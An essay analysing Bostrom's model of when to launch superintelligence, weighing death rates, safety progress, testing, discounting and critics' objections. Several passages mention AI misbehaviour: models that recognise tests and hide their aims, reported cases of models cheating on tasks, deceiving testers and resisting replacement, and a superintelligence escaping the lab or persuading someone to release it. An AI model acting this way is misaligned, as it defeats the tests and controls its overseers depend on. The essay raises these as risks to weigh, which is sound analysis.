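The lower two rows are not Bostrom's results, but they keep all his other assumptions. They suggest that the short waits he finds at moderate risk depend largely on a convenient simplification.

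If a three-year delay is best today, a shorter one will be best next year, because the risk of launching will have fallen. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued instead that the model would give a three-year delay every year, since it counts only the people alive at the time, and that the launch would therefore never come. The length of the wait does depend on whom the government counts. If it counts only people alive today, it should use a rising death rate, since that group grows older, and wait about eight years. If it counts whoever is alive each year, births keep the death rate near 0.76%, and it should wait about 11 years.

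### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds considerations one at a time. The table gives his results for a risk that falls by 10% a year, all calculated with the higher death rate.

| What the model includes | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Years of life only** | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **And a discount of 3% a year** | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
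| **And life twice as good after launch** | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| **And aversion to risk** | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, while the years lost to an early death still count almost in full. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

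A better life after launch shortens the optimal wait, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is still better than launching at any risk above 34%, even if life after launch would be infinitely good. A life that good is worth delaying to improve the chance of reaching it.

Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard utility function,

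u(x) = x<sup>1−γ</sup> ÷ (1 − γ),

where x is the amount of life, adjusted for quality and discounting, and γ measures risk aversion. Studies of people's health choices suggest a γ of about 0.26. Someone with that value would take the bet only if the chance of doubling was above 60%. This is still quite mild. In the choice between launching now and never, a γ of 0.26 lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%, if we ignore discounting. Häggström, who expects most people to refuse even a 1% risk, must think that they are far more cautious than this or care about other things.

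### Why the model favours a late pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady pace. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can study the system itself and use it to speed up their work, but progress slows after they solve the easier problems. Bostrom therefore supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next 12 months, 5% or 10% a year for another five years, and 2% a year after that.

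On these numbers, the first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk by almost half. If the risk then falls by only 5% a year, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until it arrives. The best pause after that is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in Bostrom's results, and they end at the points where he assumes that progress slows. The model therefore gives a good reason to pause late if researchers learn much more from the finished system, but the exact lengths depend mostly on the dates he chose.

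When a decision-maker can also bring AGI forward, doing so is often optimal in the model. In the scenario with a 20% risk, the best strategy is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The danger is that people will follow the advice to accelerate but not the advice to pause afterward. Without acceleration or a pause, five years of research would lower the risk from 20% to 11.8%. Acceleration followed by the full pause would lower it to 10.5%. But if competition made the pause impossible after acceleration, the launch would carry the full 20% risk. A company that uses this model to justify speed should therefore be able to show how it will stop later, which is difficult when it leads its rivals by only a few months.

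Other medical progress could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch 50 years from now, because people would be about as likely to die in that time as they now are in less than ten years. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he carefully varies the speed of safety research. The criticism is fair, because even a modest chance of better medicine reduces the number of deaths to expect from delay. In reply to another comment, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait. But weaker AI systems might increase deaths by spreading biological weapons or provoking wars, which would shorten it.

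### Launching when the tests go well

A government would not know the exact risk of a new system. In another version of Bostrom's model, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that it fails equals its current risk, so a system with a 30% risk passes seven times out of ten.

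Such a test is weak but useful. Passing the first one lowers the estimated average risk from 40% to about 24%, and failing it raises the estimate to about 64%. The best plan is to launch after enough passes and keep working after failures, instead of choosing a date in advance.

In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years while raising the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. Testing makes people better off on average in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. He warns that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

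Safety tests also help only if a dangerous system does not know how to pass them. Häggström points to growing evidence that current models are somewhat aware of their own situation, and warns that a misaligned superintelligence might use such awareness to hide its aims or abilities. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, researchers learn almost nothing from its passing.

### Whether delay buys safety

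All of these results depend on r, the speed at which waiting makes a launch safer, and nobody has measured it. Barnett thinks r would be low during a moratorium, because people make technologies safe by using them and fixing what goes wrong. Reason magazine made a similar argument against an earlier proposed moratorium, saying that safety comes from trial and error rather than exceptional foresight.

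If they are right, the formula supports an early launch. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best unless the initial risk exceeds 69%. With today's actual death rate, the limit is still high, at 39%.

Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so the lessons would have to come from weaker systems and remain true for a much stronger one.

Both sides can cite evidence from 2025 and 2026. Researchers caught models cheating on tasks, disobeying instructions, deceiving the people who tested them and, in some contrived situations, resisting replacement. Some models also seemed to notice when they were being tested and to behave differently. Barnett can point out that people found these faults by building and using the models, long before any model was able to kill everyone. His opponents can answer that the faults persist after years of use, and that models'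 ability to recognise tests makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. I would give this last point more weight for superintelligence, because people can learn from using a system only if they see its failures.

However, Barnett's argument counts much more against an early halt than against a late pause. If developers finish a new system and hold it back for a year, people can keep using weaker systems and learning from them. Bostrom also assumes that safety research is slower before AGI exists, so he and Barnett largely agree on this point.

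In an earlier post, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett also doubted that companies could prove their systems safe even within decades, unless researchers made a breakthrough in understanding how the systems work inside. Bostrom's model requires much less than proof, since its basic version allows launch at a risk of 18.6%. But someone must still be able to tell a risk of 18.6% from one of 40%, and Bostrom's own tests usually cannot distinguish 10% from 20%.

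Bostrom's model also leaves out a danger of pausing late. It places the entire risk of an AI catastrophe at the moment of launch, so researchers can safely study the finished system for years. A real superintelligence might escape from the laboratory or persuade someone to release it during that time. In the formula, a yearly chance of this would act like extra deaths during the pause and shorten the best wait.

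### Who gains from an early launch

People who are likely to die soon have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom says that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. The next table, which is not his, uses his formula to show how much they differ. It gives the risk below which each person would do best to launch immediately, if they considered only their own remaining years and the risk was falling by 10% a year.

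| Yearly chance of dying | For example | Launch at once if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | A healthy 30-year-old | 0.3% |
| **1%** | A 60-year-old | 8% |
| **5%** | An 80-year-old | 32% |
| **30%** | A gravely ill patient | 74% |

If launch carries a 20% risk, only someone with more than a 2.7% chance of dying each year should want to launch immediately. In rich countries, that is roughly people over 70 and the seriously ill. The median person in the world is a little over 30, so a large majority would do better to wait. Bostrom's average wait of eight months therefore suits very few individuals.

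Bostrom argues that having young populations does not give poor countries a reason to prefer delay, since their people still have fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries and have more to gain from the abundance that superintelligence might bring. Love for relatives probably makes little difference overall, because grandparents may want more caution for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want more speed for their grandparents' sake.

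Prioritarianism is the moral view that benefits matter more when they go to the worst off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and cannot wait for the odds of a successful launch to improve. The argument is strongest if we judge how badly off people are by the years they have left, and weaker if we judge by their lives as a whole. A child who dies at five in a failed launch has had far less life than an 80-year-old who dies while waiting, so a prioritarian could reasonably give the child's loss more weight.

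Bostrom also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and more years add little. He accepts that this view would justify much longer waits but rejects it, arguing that old age is unattractive mainly when it brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it provides little evidence about how much anyone would value their 900th year.

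### People who do not exist yet

Many commenters objected that the paper ignores future generations, and one compared its approach to planning for someone who does not want to die and does not mind killing others. Bostrom replied that he was working out what the person-affecting view implies because it may be one part of a more plausible position, and that he was not endorsing it. He noted that he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers.

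That reply justifies writing the paper, but the conclusions change quickly once future people count even a little. Another commenter assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. At an initial risk of 20%, the best selfish plan offers a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Accepting 10% less, or 1,008 years, allows a wait of 11 years. The same percentage sacrifice allows a delay of at least four years in every case in Bostrom's basic table.

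Expected lifespan changes very slowly around the best launch date. With a 20% risk, waiting eight months adds less than one year to the 1,120 years people could expect from an immediate launch. Many dates therefore give almost the same result in the model, and a modest concern for anything it leaves out can decide between them.

A model from 2021 by Binder, which Bostrom cites, shows what happens if only humanity's survival counts. Each year of waiting carries some chance of extinction from other causes, and an aligned superintelligence would remove it. The best time to launch is when the chance of a good launch is growing, in relative terms, exactly as fast as that yearly chance. If h is the yearly chance of extinction, this happens at a risk of

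h ÷ (h + r).

Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance per year of ending humanity, and that safety research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year. Developers should then delay launch until the risk from AI falls to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years if it starts at 20%. Ordinary deaths do not shorten the wait, because humanity survives them.

In Binder's model, the interests of humanity and the people who build AI can also conflict. A government that fears losing a war may face a much higher yearly risk to its own survival than humanity does, so it will accept a more dangerous launch. Sharing a new safety technique could then increase the chance of extinction, because it might make a system just safe enough for the government to launch when humanity would do better to wait.

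Binder's formula and the commenter's sacrifice both depend on the assumption that preventing an AI catastrophe benefits later generations. Barnett disputes this because AIs might build a civilisation of their own, so neither resolves his doubts about the far future.

### If people do not live for 1,400 years

Critics also called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. One said that a lifespan of a billion years would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom admitted picking the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that the critic's claim is false for his fuller models, which include discounting and risk aversion.

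The claim is also false for the basic formula. With a billion-year lifespan, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year still justifies waiting about nine years, almost the same as before. A very long life increases the value of a successful launch, but it also increases the loss from a failed one.

The case for haste depends on a large extension of life, though it hardly matters whether that means 1,400 years or a billion. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait at an initial risk of 20% would be almost 11 years instead of eight months. The case also depends on most people receiving the treatment, since a few thousand very long lives would barely raise the average.

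### Killing 97% to save 3%

A commenter pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model would justify killing 97% of people to lengthen the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives.

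The commenter replied that the problem remains in the more careful version, which includes safety progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that version recommends launching when the risk is still 32%. A certain loss of 32% of humanity would be horrific, but the survivors could rebuild, so anyone who cares about future generations should prefer it to a 32% chance of losing everyone. This comparison is a strong reason not to choose a launch date on life expectancy alone, though it does not refute Bostrom's arithmetic.

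### Growth, risk and spending on safety

In the economist Charles Jones's simplest model (*The A.I. Dilemma*, 2024), AI makes living standards grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Society decides how long to run it before stopping for good and keeping the gains. Waiting does not make AI safer in this model, so society is choosing how much extinction risk to accept in exchange for wealth.

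How long society should run AI depends on how quickly extra income adds less to people's satisfaction, which γ measures. Suppose that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction (γ = 1), society should run AI for 40 years, which would raise living standards about 55-fold but carry a 33% total risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster (γ = 2), society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

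As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. A rich person may have little use for another car but still want another healthy decade. Bostrom and Jones therefore agree that longer life justifies a large gamble much more than economic growth does. Houlden later extended Jones's model to include growth without AI and to let pauses and investment make AI safer.

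Governments can also spend money to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares the danger with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Under most of his assumptions, Jones finds it worthwhile to spend at least 1% of national output a year on reducing the risk, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

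Spending more on safety research could reduce the conflict between safety and speed. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 18.6%. If more money and researchers could make the risk fall by 50% a year, the best wait would be 3.9 years and the risk at launch 3.4%. Both dying patients and people who fear extinction would gain. Money may not speed up the research that much, since some experiments take time and good researchers are scarce. But a government could find out without first deciding how long to delay a launch.
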